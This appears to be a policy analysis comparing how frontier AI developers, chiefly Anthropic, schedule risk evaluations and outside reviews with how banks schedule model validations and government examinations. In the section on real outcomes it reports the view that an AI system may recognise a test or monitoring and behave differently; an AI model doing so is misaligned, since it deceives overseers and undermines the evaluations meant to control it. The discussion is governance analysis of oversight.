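According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the August report was still the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page on 12 November, so version 3.4 was still in force. This does not prove that the company missed a deadline. It may have decided that neither Model 3 nor Model 4 was significantly more dangerous than earlier models, or it may have analysed them elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce when it considers an update and decides against it.

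According to The Next Web, the August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. That is nearly twice the longest interval between risk reports. Developers need continuous checks on whether safeguards are running to catch this kind of problem, and can use a report to explain it afterwards. Anthropic's verdict on safety was also worse in the August report than in February's, so its view of its own risk had changed within a single reporting cycle.

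### How long the outside reviews took

METR reviewed the section on automated research in both 2026 reports. METR (2026) dated its review of the February report 8 May, 73 days after version 3.0 took effect. Its review of the August report came 83 days after publication. Anthropic's 30-day target starts when the reviewer receives the private version, but neither date of receipt is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews met the target. The reviews could have been late, or Anthropic could have sent the reports late.

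The first review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's interpretation of a survey of how staff used the models, citing the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. METR also noted that the report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The criticism was still worth having, but it would have been more useful before Anthropic had surpassed the model it concerned.

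The policy didn't require a review of the August report, because Anthropic had concluded that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two, which is its threshold for automated research. Anthropic chose to have the report reviewed anyway, as part of the eleven-week study described above. It says it will try to work toward having reviews completed before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. If it did, outside criticism could affect the decisions in the report instead of arriving weeks after them.

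### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had crossed this threshold for automated research, but the announcement leaves the next deadline unclear.

A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with the automation of research, and in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling in speed means making two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.

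Zinner uses the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing to trace how the company's account changed twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

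The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Allowing for expectations makes sense because much of the evidence comes late. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is finished, and a developer that waited for the scores would use up some of its safety buffer before reacting.

The August figures show that the earlier decision was close. METR calculated from the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated this. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. No evaluation schedule can resolve a dispute over whether the true factor is 1.97 or 2. A developer could make such disputes matter less by setting an earlier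 threshold, say at a factor of 1.5, that triggers an outside review and more frequent reports. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it does not set one.

Anthropic's policy can be read either way on whether the November announcement makes an external review mandatory. The policy requires a review for a report that covers a "highly capable" model, and the definition refers to a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic met the threshold through its expected rate of progress and has not publicly named a model that crossed it. However, its plan for this threshold includes risk reports "subject to external review" by at least one qualified outsider. The natural reading is that the next report should have a full external review, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by saying so.

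The same problem affects off-cycle updates. If Anthropic's conclusion also meant that an internal model posed significantly greater risks, the company had 30 days to publish an analysis, which would have made it due by 10 December 2026 at the latest. If the conclusion was only about future models, no deadline applied. ETV Bharat reports that on 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, without giving a specific date.

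### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set the smallest increase in compute between tests of the early policies. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any meaningful change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute doubled every 60 days, OpenAI would test after 60 days, Anthropic after 120 and Google DeepMind after 155, unless another trigger came first.

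| Company | Year of the rule | When the company tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | At more than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model; when an agent substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it; after significant changes in how it deploys a model |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | At every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
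| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Regularly, with an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous |
| Naver (South Korea) | 2024 | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | 2025 | During and after pre-training, and before deployment |
| Amazon | 2025 | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to deployed models |

The 2025 rules are harder to check than the 2023 ones. An outsider who knew how much compute OpenAI had used could have worked out roughly when a test was due under the 2023 framework. Under the 2025 version, they would also have to know whether the company considered an agent's advance "substantial". But the later framework covers things a compute trigger misses, such as a change in who can use a model and with which tools.

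OpenAI also divided its testing into automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, and slower expert studies, which check what the automated results mean. This is a sensible way to combine speed with depth, as long as the automated tests are hard enough to reveal when an expert study is needed.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. In November it described its practice as including a safety review before each wider use of a model, which is in some respects stricter than the 2025 framework. Anyone checking OpenAI's compliance should first find out which text the company considers binding, because a description of current practice is easier to change than a formal commitment.

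Google DeepMind's newer rule comes closest to the reasoning behind the buffer formula. Its early warning tests should raise an alert while there is still time before a model reaches a dangerous level, and the company may test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. But the rule doesn't specify the size of the buffer or the interval between tests, so an outsider who accepts a doubling time of 122 days can't calculate whether Google DeepMind is testing often enough. Outsiders could check this if the company published even a rough buffer and its expected response time.

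Naver's rule of testing every three months is easy to verify, but a fixed interval does not ensure that the tests are good. METR's comparison found that nine of twelve companies committed to when or how often they would evaluate, but that count includes vague commitments to test "regularly" as well as specific ones to test every three months.

### Reasons to let developers choose

Developers have information that would help anyone choose evaluation dates. Anthropic knew when the training of Models 2, 3 and 4 would end, and could have planned tests for those weeks. The public did not learn about Models 3 and 4 until METR published its study in November, after both runs had ended. A regulator setting a date in advance without this information might have picked a month when none of these runs was ending.

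A company can also revise its own rules quickly. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 in 134 days. In that time it gave the trust the power to request external reviews, refined the rules for off-cycle updates, and adopted a policy of disclosing every redaction in its public reports. A legislature would have needed much longer to make these improvements.

Late in November, Anthropic also decided to slow the development of its new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports a six-week delay until January, when the company will assess its progress and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The January assessment is a useful example of a developer-set date because the company has said in advance what it will do if progress is unsatisfactory. However, it hasn't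 said how it will measure progress, and Anthropic, which bears the cost of the delay, will itself decide whether to end it.

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Companies had tried out capability thresholds and periodic assessments before anyone had to write them into law, and had discovered some of the problems. For example, Anthropic's overrun in 2024 showed that a deadline set without regard to how long good tests take can make the tests worse.

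### What a developer-set schedule leaves open

Anthropic's response to the overrun also shows the main weakness of these schedules, which is that developers can loosen them without independent approval. Anthropic missed a three-month limit by three days and replaced it with a six-month limit. A bank or an airline that found an inspection interval inconvenient would usually have to persuade somebody else before changing it, but Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The company was open about the miss and gave a plausible reason, which counts in its favor, but nobody independent had to agree that six months was safe.

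Anthropic can also redefine the events that trigger its duties. Between the February and August reports, it revised its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July. Under the July version, it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI had made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic feedback loop, which should make progress accelerate. That may be right, but the change also affected when outside review would become mandatory. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the policy changes, so readers could at least see that the threshold had changed.

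thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the basic design principle of the new policy and argues that the move to version 3.0 broke promises on which many people had relied. The most important of these was not about evaluation dates. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. If a late test no longer leads to a pause, missing the test date costs the developer less.

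Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It would still delay development in some cases, for example if it had a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the risk was contained.

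This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a much weaker defence of loose evaluation dates. A company that publishes a report two months earlier, or tests an internal model before staff start using it, gives up some staff time and computing power but does not have to stop development, so competitors would gain little. Anthropic could therefore adopt a firm maximum age for its test results even if nobody else did.

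Anthropic's reply about vague wording is stronger. The company says that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that its own earlier methods became outdated as research advanced. Precise rules about methods do become outdated, but rules about dates don't have to, because a company can set a deadline for answering a question without fixing the method. For example, it could promise to decide within 14 days of first internal use whether a model needs an off-cycle update, and to publish the decision within another 30 days, with any redactions security requires.

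The policy sets no outside penalty if Anthropic misses a date, and the company relies on people noticing. It has to publish each new version of the policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Since July, the policy has called for at least 200 employees to receive the full risk report, while other regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full text. Employees can spot omissions that outsiders can't, but 200 people in a growing company are a weaker check than the earlier rule provided.

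Anthropic's policy states that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Until a law or another outside party sets the dates, a reader can judge a developer's schedule by checking what the company did after it last missed a deadline. Anthropic disclosed its missed deadline and then gave itself three more months.

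## How banks schedule model reviews and examinations

An American bank can now change how often it reviews its own models without asking permission, much as Anthropic changed its testing interval in 2024, but it can't change how often government examiners review the bank. In a model review, people working for the bank check whether a model, such as a formula that predicts loan defaults, still works. In an examination, the government checks the condition of the whole bank, including how it manages its models.

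Banks check and control their models through a practice called model risk management. The risk is that a model produces wrong results, or that staff use a sound model for something it can't do. Validation is the part of this work that assesses whether a model performs as intended and where it fails.

### The annual review of 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its letter number, SR 11-7, was the standard American text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve, the central bank and also a bank supervisor, wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

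Under this guidance, validation began before a bank relied on a model and continued for as long as the bank used it. Validators assessed the model's design and the evidence behind it. Once the model was in use, they monitored whether changes in products, customers or markets meant it needed adjusting. They also compared its outputs with actual outcomes, such as predicted defaults with real ones. The bank was supposed to make this comparison at a frequency that matched the model's forecast horizon. If a model predicts defaults over twelve months, nobody can fully check its forecasts for new loans until those loans are a year old, even if the bank schedules reviews more often.

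Validators generally had to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. The model's developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", which required reviewers to have the right incentives, enough competence to understand the model and enough influence to be listened to.

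The Federal Reserve wanted banks to review each model periodically, "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. A bank could therefore review a model every year and conclude each time that it didn't need another full validation. The Federal Reserve's guidance also described it as good practice to put every model through the full validation process "at some fixed interval", but did not specify the interval.

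Some banks took that interval to mean a year. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), even small banks with simple models ran full validations annually, or set up in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed. In October 2025 the agency announced that community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets, did not have to validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, if the bank had reasonable grounds for its choice.

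### Timing without a fixed interval

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), sets no annual interval. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data, and "other practical constraints".

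A bank decides how much attention to give a model based on its materiality, which combines how much business depends on the model with how important its purpose is. A model that sets prices for a large loan portfolio is material, and so are most models used to meet regulatory requirements. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more.

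Validation still generally comes before first use. But a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limits and adds controls, such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. The 2026 text is also less strict about independence. It says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation, although anyone who challenges a model still needs to be independent enough to be objective.

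The largest change is in the status of the guidance. The agencies say it contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who finds a credit model that nobody has validated in five years can therefore object if the model is endangering the bank, but not just because five years have passed.

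The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. The agencies also wanted an approach that fits each bank's size, complexity and use of models. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Suppose a bank has 400 models and each full validation takes four weeks of one person's time. Validating every model annually would take 1,600 weeks of work a year, or about 35 full-time staff. If the bank instead validated its 40 most important models every year, the next 120 every two years and the remaining 240 every four years, it would need an average of 640 weeks a year, or about 14 staff. Even if it spent twice as long on each of the 40 most important models, it would need fewer than 18 staff.

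That is a good argument for different intervals, but not for having no outer limit. Whoever puts a model in the four-year group also decides how much the bank spends on checking it, and may not notice when the model becomes more important. The old annual review could catch this with little work, because somebody only had to check whether each model's last validation was still good enough. The agencies could have kept that review and dropped the expectation of frequent full validations. Banks can still choose to do the annual check, and careful ones probably will.

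### Generative AI, which the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and some machine learning, but not generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which acts on its own. The agencies call these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the agencies' plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them. For now, each bank has to rely on its general risk management to handle them.

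The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the American government's new term for AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. The OCC wants examiners to focus most on what happens if a system fails and how much it can do by itself. A simple program that is allowed to start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

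According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that give varying answers to the same input, or whose behavior changes when somebody alters a prompt or a supplier updates the software. Steptoe adds that a change in an agent's authority or access to customer information can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank that acted on this would start a new review whenever an agent gained a permission, but the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, so banks are not obliged to do so.

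### Britain's principles

The British equivalent, SS1/23, kept more of the older approach. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". Unlike SR 26-2, they do not exclude generative AI. They cover fewer banks, however, because the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, limited them to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

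Under the 2023 text, a bank sorts its models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and independent staff revalidate each model as often as its tier warrants. They check whether the model has worked as intended and whether earlier findings still hold. The bank chooses the interval, as it does under the new American guidance. But British supervisors expect a regular cycle for each tier and, unlike American supervisors, have not promised to refrain from criticism.

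Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* explains that since an amendment in April 2026, the authority has assessed these banks' stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of a separate statement from 2018. Lagan thinks this seemingly administrative change closed a gap, because models for stress tests and for a bank's own assessment of its capital must now meet the same standard as those for credit and market risk. Also in April, American supervisors loosened their expectations for model reviews.

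### One credit model through its first year

A hypothetical bank builds a model that estimates the chance that a personal loan will default within twelve months. The bank decides in advance to revalidate the model if the number of customers behind on their payments exceeds the forecast by more than 25%.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | Developers finish the model and record its purpose, which is to score loans to existing customers |
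| February–March | Independent validators check the design and data, and test the model on past loans that the developers had set aside. It underestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, so staff have to review those by hand |
| 1 April | The bank starts using the model and monitors it monthly |
| September | The bank begins lending through a price-comparison website, mostly to new customers |
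| Late December | Of the 5,000 website loans made in September, 80 are at least 30 days late. The model's forecast implied 50 |
| January | Managers cap lending through the website, and validators begin a full revalidation |
| March | Validators approve a recalibrated model for new customers |

The December count is 60% above the forecast of 50, far beyond the bank's limit. That gap is too large to be luck, because if customers fall behind independently, chance would seldom move the count more than about 14 from the forecast. In a recession many customers fall behind together, so the validators would also have to check whether the economy or the model caused the excess. Here the existing customers were paying as expected, which suggests the problem is how the model treats new ones.

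Late payments gave a much earlier warning than defaults could have, because the bank will not have a full year of outcomes for the September loans until the following September. The annual review under the 2011 guidance, counted from the model's first use, would have been due by 1 April, about three months after monitoring detected the problem.

Even so, the bank was late, because launching the website took the model beyond its recorded purpose. Both the old and the new American guidance treat that as a reason for further analysis. If the bank lent to 5,000 website customers a month, it made about 20,000 loans on unreliable scores by the end of December. A revalidation before the launch would have avoided most of that, so the bank's list of triggers should have included new sales channels as well as a limit on late payments.

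More frequent reports would not have helped a smaller bank much. With 200 website loans a month, the forecast would be two late payers, and just one more, which could happen by chance, would exceed the limit. The bank would have to pool several months of loans to distinguish a real change from chance, or rely more on events such as the launch to prompt a review.

A government examiner who visited in October would have found a complete validation report and no late payments yet. The examiner could have found the problem only by asking why nobody had revalidated the model before the launch. Examiners rarely have time to rebuild a bank's models, so they mostly judge whether the bank's own process would catch its mistakes.

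### When examiners visit

Congress set the interval for examinations in 1991, after a decade in which many banks failed. According to the OCC's *Examinations* (2025), the agency must by law conduct a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months. The general rule is 12 months, with an extension to 18 for certain small, well-capitalised institutions, according to Mondaq's *OCC bulletins and proposed rules provide relief for community banks*.

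To qualify for the 18-month interval, a bank must have less than $3 billion in assets, a limit Congress last raised in 2018. It also needs sound capital and management and a good rating from its last examination. It loses the longer interval if a supervisor brings a formal enforcement case against it or if it has changed owners in the past year. The interval is a maximum, and supervisors may always examine a bank sooner. For many state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners alternate examinations.

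The statutory interval has not changed, but on 1 January 2026 the OCC stopped requiring its examiners to carry out extra activities at fixed frequencies in community banks. The table lists some of the minimums it had set by policy.

| Activity | Minimum frequency before 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess the risk of discrimination in lending | Every examination cycle |
| Test transactions for flood insurance | Once every three cycles |
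| Assess how the bank serves its local community | Every 24–75 months |
| Examine derivatives and trading, at banks active in them | Every year |
| Follow up on problems the bank has been told to correct | Every quarter, unless a senior examiner approved another date |

At a bank on an 18-month cycle, "once every three cycles" meant that examiners could go four and a half years without doing the flood-insurance test. That minimum gave customers little protection, and the OCC could reasonably prefer to send examiners where they expected to find problems. Dropping the quarterly follow-ups is harder to justify, because they concerned faults that examiners had already found. The OCC says its examiners will still follow up "at appropriate times", but they no longer have a standard date for checking on a bank that is slow to fix a fault.

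The agency also wants its examiners to rely more on quarterly monitoring from their own offices. They analyse financial indicators, discuss changes in operations and staff with the bank's managers, and look for rapid growth. They use the findings to decide what to examine on site. So a community bank has a light check about every three months and a thorough one every 12 to 18 months.

### The largest banks and their stress tests

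Each of the largest banks has a team of examiners that monitors it throughout the year, often from offices inside the bank, with regular access to its managers and internal reports. The team plans a series of targeted examinations, for example of the trading desk in spring and computer security in autumn, and combines the findings into ratings about once a year. This work as a whole satisfies the statutory requirement for a full examination.

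Supervisors with permanent access to a bank can still be slow to assess it. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and the Federal Reserve moved it from its program for regional banks to the one for large banks. In *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Fed official in charge of supervision, found that the move had delayed the supervisors' assessment. They did not issue their first ratings under the large-bank system until August 2022, and the bank failed the following March. Barr also found that they had acted too slowly on weaknesses they had already identified.

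Banks also undergo regular stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. The Federal Reserve tests the largest American banks every year and some smaller ones, broadly those with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, every two years. The main European Union test runs every two years, and the Bank of England switched its full test from every year to every two years starting in 2025.

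Even when a bank is tested every year, its capital requirement can depend on old data. Under the Federal Reserve's traditional timetable, the test starts from the bank's accounts on 31 December. The results come out by the end of June, and the capital requirement based on them applies from 1 October through the following September. The data are nine months old when the requirement takes effect and 21 months old when it ends. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results of two consecutive years. Capital requirements would vary less from year to year, but old data would affect them for longer.

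The Federal Reserve can accept this delay because stress tests are deliberately severe. If a bank has enough capital for a deep recession, moderate changes during the year should not use it up. This margin partly makes up for the delay, but it is too small when a bank changes faster than the people who set it expected.

### How quickly examination findings age

The 12-month interval came from Congress rather than from an experiment, but economists have since tried to measure how long an examination stays useful. Much of this research relies on the rating, from 1 (best) to 5, that American examiners give each bank. The rating was known as CAMEL, for capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, until supervisors added a sixth component for market risk in the 1990s.

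Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared examiners' latest ratings with a statistical model as predictors of bank failure. The model used only the accounts that banks publish every quarter. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model was usually more accurate than the rating. Examiners see confidential files and talk to managers, but within about six months, newer public figures had outweighed that advantage.

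If a bank is examined every 12 months, its rating is more than six months old half of the time. On an 18-month cycle, the rating is that old two-thirds of the time. During those periods, supervisors would have done better to read the bank's latest accounts than to rely on the rating alone, which supports the OCC's emphasis on quarterly monitoring.

Examinations may still be necessary because the statistical model relies on the banks' own accounts, and examiners help ensure that those accounts record troubled loans as losses. If examiners came less often, the accounts might become less reliable, and so might the model. The study could not measure this effect because it compared the two sources during a period when examinations were taking place. That period also had an unusually large number of bank failures, and the relationship between accounts and failure may be different in calmer years.

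Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that the private information from a bank examination remains useful for six to twelve quarters, or one and a half to three years. They tried to predict the rating a bank would receive at its next examination from its public accounts, then checked whether adding its previous rating improved the prediction. If it did, the earlier examination still contained useful information that outsiders couldn't see. That information lost its value sooner when the industry was under stress, and considerably sooner for troubled banks than for healthy ones. Hirtle and Lopez considered annual examinations reasonable, particularly in bad times.

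These results are compatible because Cole and Gunther measured when an old rating becomes less informative than new accounts, while Hirtle and Lopez measured when it no longer adds anything to them. A rating can be less informative than new accounts after six months and still add to them after eighteen. A supervisor with good quarterly data can therefore leave more time between examinations than one without.

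Hirtle and Lopez may have overestimated how long the information from an examination stays useful. They used the next rating as the measure of a bank's true condition, but examiners read the previous report before they visit and may repeat its conclusions when the evidence is unclear. The old rating would then predict the new one partly because it had influenced the examiners. Both studies measured how fast the condition of banks changes, so neither figure can be applied to AI models, which may change much faster.

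The finding about troubled banks is probably the most useful for setting a schedule. If information about weak institutions goes out of date faster, a single interval will be too long for the weak ones or wastefully short for the rest. The statute already reflects this to some extent, because a bank with a poor rating doesn't qualify for the 18-month interval.

### What happens when examiners come more or less often

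An examination may also change how a bank behaves. This is hard to measure because supervisors examine troubled banks more often. In a simple comparison, frequently examined banks would look worse even if the examinations helped them.

Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu (2014) got around this problem in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* by using the size limit in the statute. A healthy bank just below the limit may wait 18 months between examinations, while one just above it must be examined every 12 months. The two banks are otherwise much alike, so if performance jumps at the limit, the difference in examination frequency is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Congress has moved the limit several times, for example from $250 million to $500 million in assets in 2007, which makes it less likely that some other trait of banks of a particular size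 explains the result.

Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations raised banks' profits, mainly by reducing late payments and losses on their loans. Their result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of all banks would be, and it goes against the common complaint that examinations only cost banks money.

The study measures the effect on banks close to the threshold, which were small and mostly healthy, so it can't show what a shorter interval would do for a bank with a trillion dollars in assets. The rule sets only a minimum frequency, and supervisors sometimes visit banks below the threshold as often as those above it, which would make the measured effect too small. Some banks might also hold back their growth to stay below the threshold, and they could differ from banks that don't. The study also doesn't show how short the interval should be, because a benefit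 from moving from 18 months to 12 doesn't mean that moving to six would bring another.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) examines a much larger change. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions (which mainly took deposits and made home loans) in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Roughly three-quarters of its supervisory staff chose not to move. Examinations fell sharply, and the office took about two years to recover. Because the savings institutions did not cause the move, the researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare them with similar institutions whose supervision had not changed.

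The institutions that lost their supervisors took much more risk, growing faster and moving into riskier property investments. More of them later failed, at a higher cost to the public. They had to meet the same capital rules as institutions elsewhere, so the rules alone did not prevent the added risk once few people were checking.

This is the best evidence that a collapse in examinations does serious harm, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the longer intervals. The office also lost experienced examiners, and their replacements may have missed problems they would have caught. The timing made matters worse too. Congress had recently allowed savings institutions to make riskier investments, deposit insurance protected their customers from the losses, and property prices in Texas later crashed. In a calmer market, two years with few examinations might have led to much smaller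 losses.

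## Bank-style cycles and developer-set schedules compared

Frontier developers still choose most of their own review dates, while banks can't postpone their examinations. People who want to change how AI reviews are scheduled often point to banking, and the usual reply is that AI changes too fast for a bank-style examination schedule.

In this comparison, a bank-style cycle means a recurring review by outsiders at intervals the company cannot extend.

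### Speed of change

Periodic review works best when the system being reviewed changes little between reviews. Sharma (2026) argues in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the 2011 American guidance assumed stable models with clear limits, whereas an AI agent may change materially between validation cycles. Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, would keep independent validation and add continuous monitoring.

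Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, go further and want monitoring in real time instead of on an audit calendar. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains itself every month and relies on a supplier's language model that the fund can't inspect. If the supplier upgrades its model, the strategy's returns could shift without triggering an alert. They have run their monitor only on synthetic data, which shows that it can be computed, but nobody knows whether it would detect problems at a real fund.

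Both critiques concern systems that may keep learning while in use. A frontier developer more often releases a fixed version and later replaces it. That makes changes easier to catch, because each new version, tool or permission has a date. But a yearly review could miss several versions.

In April, the American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on how banks review their own models. The exclusion gives the critics a good reason not to copy a validation calendar for frontier AI. Because it concerns banks' own reviews, it does little to justify keeping examiners out of frontier developers.

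Chief executives of AI companies also complain about slow institutions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The model guidance for banks was similarly slow to change, going fifteen years without a replacement. Amodei has since called for legislation, so he isn't arguing that developers should be left alone. But a developer that sets its own schedule can respond to a new model within days, so this approach is faster if the developer uses that freedom to test sooner.

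### Real outcomes to check against

A developer can't check a prediction that the risk of catastrophe is low the way a bank can check a prediction of 50 late payments, by counting them a few months later.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider which parts of bank practice would work for AI agents. Both work for the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They point out that harmful actions are rare and that attackers change their methods to get around defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future risk. Unlike a credit model, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

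They think banks' model inventories, design reviews, and the separation of builders, risk staff and auditors from one another would transfer to frontier AI. Independent challenge and ongoing monitoring would transfer only in part, because the opponent adapts and the system may detect that it is being watched.

Neither kind of schedule solves this problem, but both can include smaller predictions that somebody can check. A developer could forecast how a model will score on a new test, or how often monitors will catch it breaking a rule, and publish the results a few weeks later. A supervisor who saw several companies' near misses would also have more evidence than any single company.

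### Independence

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a bank-style cycle. The paper examines Anthropic's comparison of its embedded evaluators with bank supervisors and finds that evaluators with a desk in the building and the right to publish still lack three things supervisors have. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everybody knows the next step in advance. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

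A developer that sets its own schedule can also decide that no review is due. Banks can't make that decision, and this restriction is probably the most valuable part of bank supervision for a frontier AI supervisor to adopt. Regular visits also avoid the suspicion that would arise if supervisors came only when something looked wrong.

Strong powers don't help if a supervisor doesn't use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. A reviewer's funding and appointment must also be independent of the developer, since a developer that hires and pays its reviewer can choose a lenient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating developers contribute to a pooled fund run by an independent body.

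### Knowledge of coming models

Developers know when their training runs will end and roughly what they hope to get from them. Writing about British and European regulation, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models, while the firms that use them, and those firms' regulators, often don't. They also expect supervision after the event to become ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI.

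Although Microsoft funded the research, Reed and colleagues want regulators to become more active and to oversee the rest of the AI supply chain, including developers. Resident examiners at large banks don't have to guess what the bank will do next. A supervisor of AI developers could close much of the information gap by requiring a confidential list of planned training runs.

### Comparability and cost

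US examiners rate every bank on the same scale, and stress tests of the largest banks all start from the same date. Frontier developers use different thresholds, tests and coverage dates, so a reader can't tell from Anthropic's August report and OpenAI's November account which company carries more risk. Making such reports comparable would require an outside body or an agreement among the companies.

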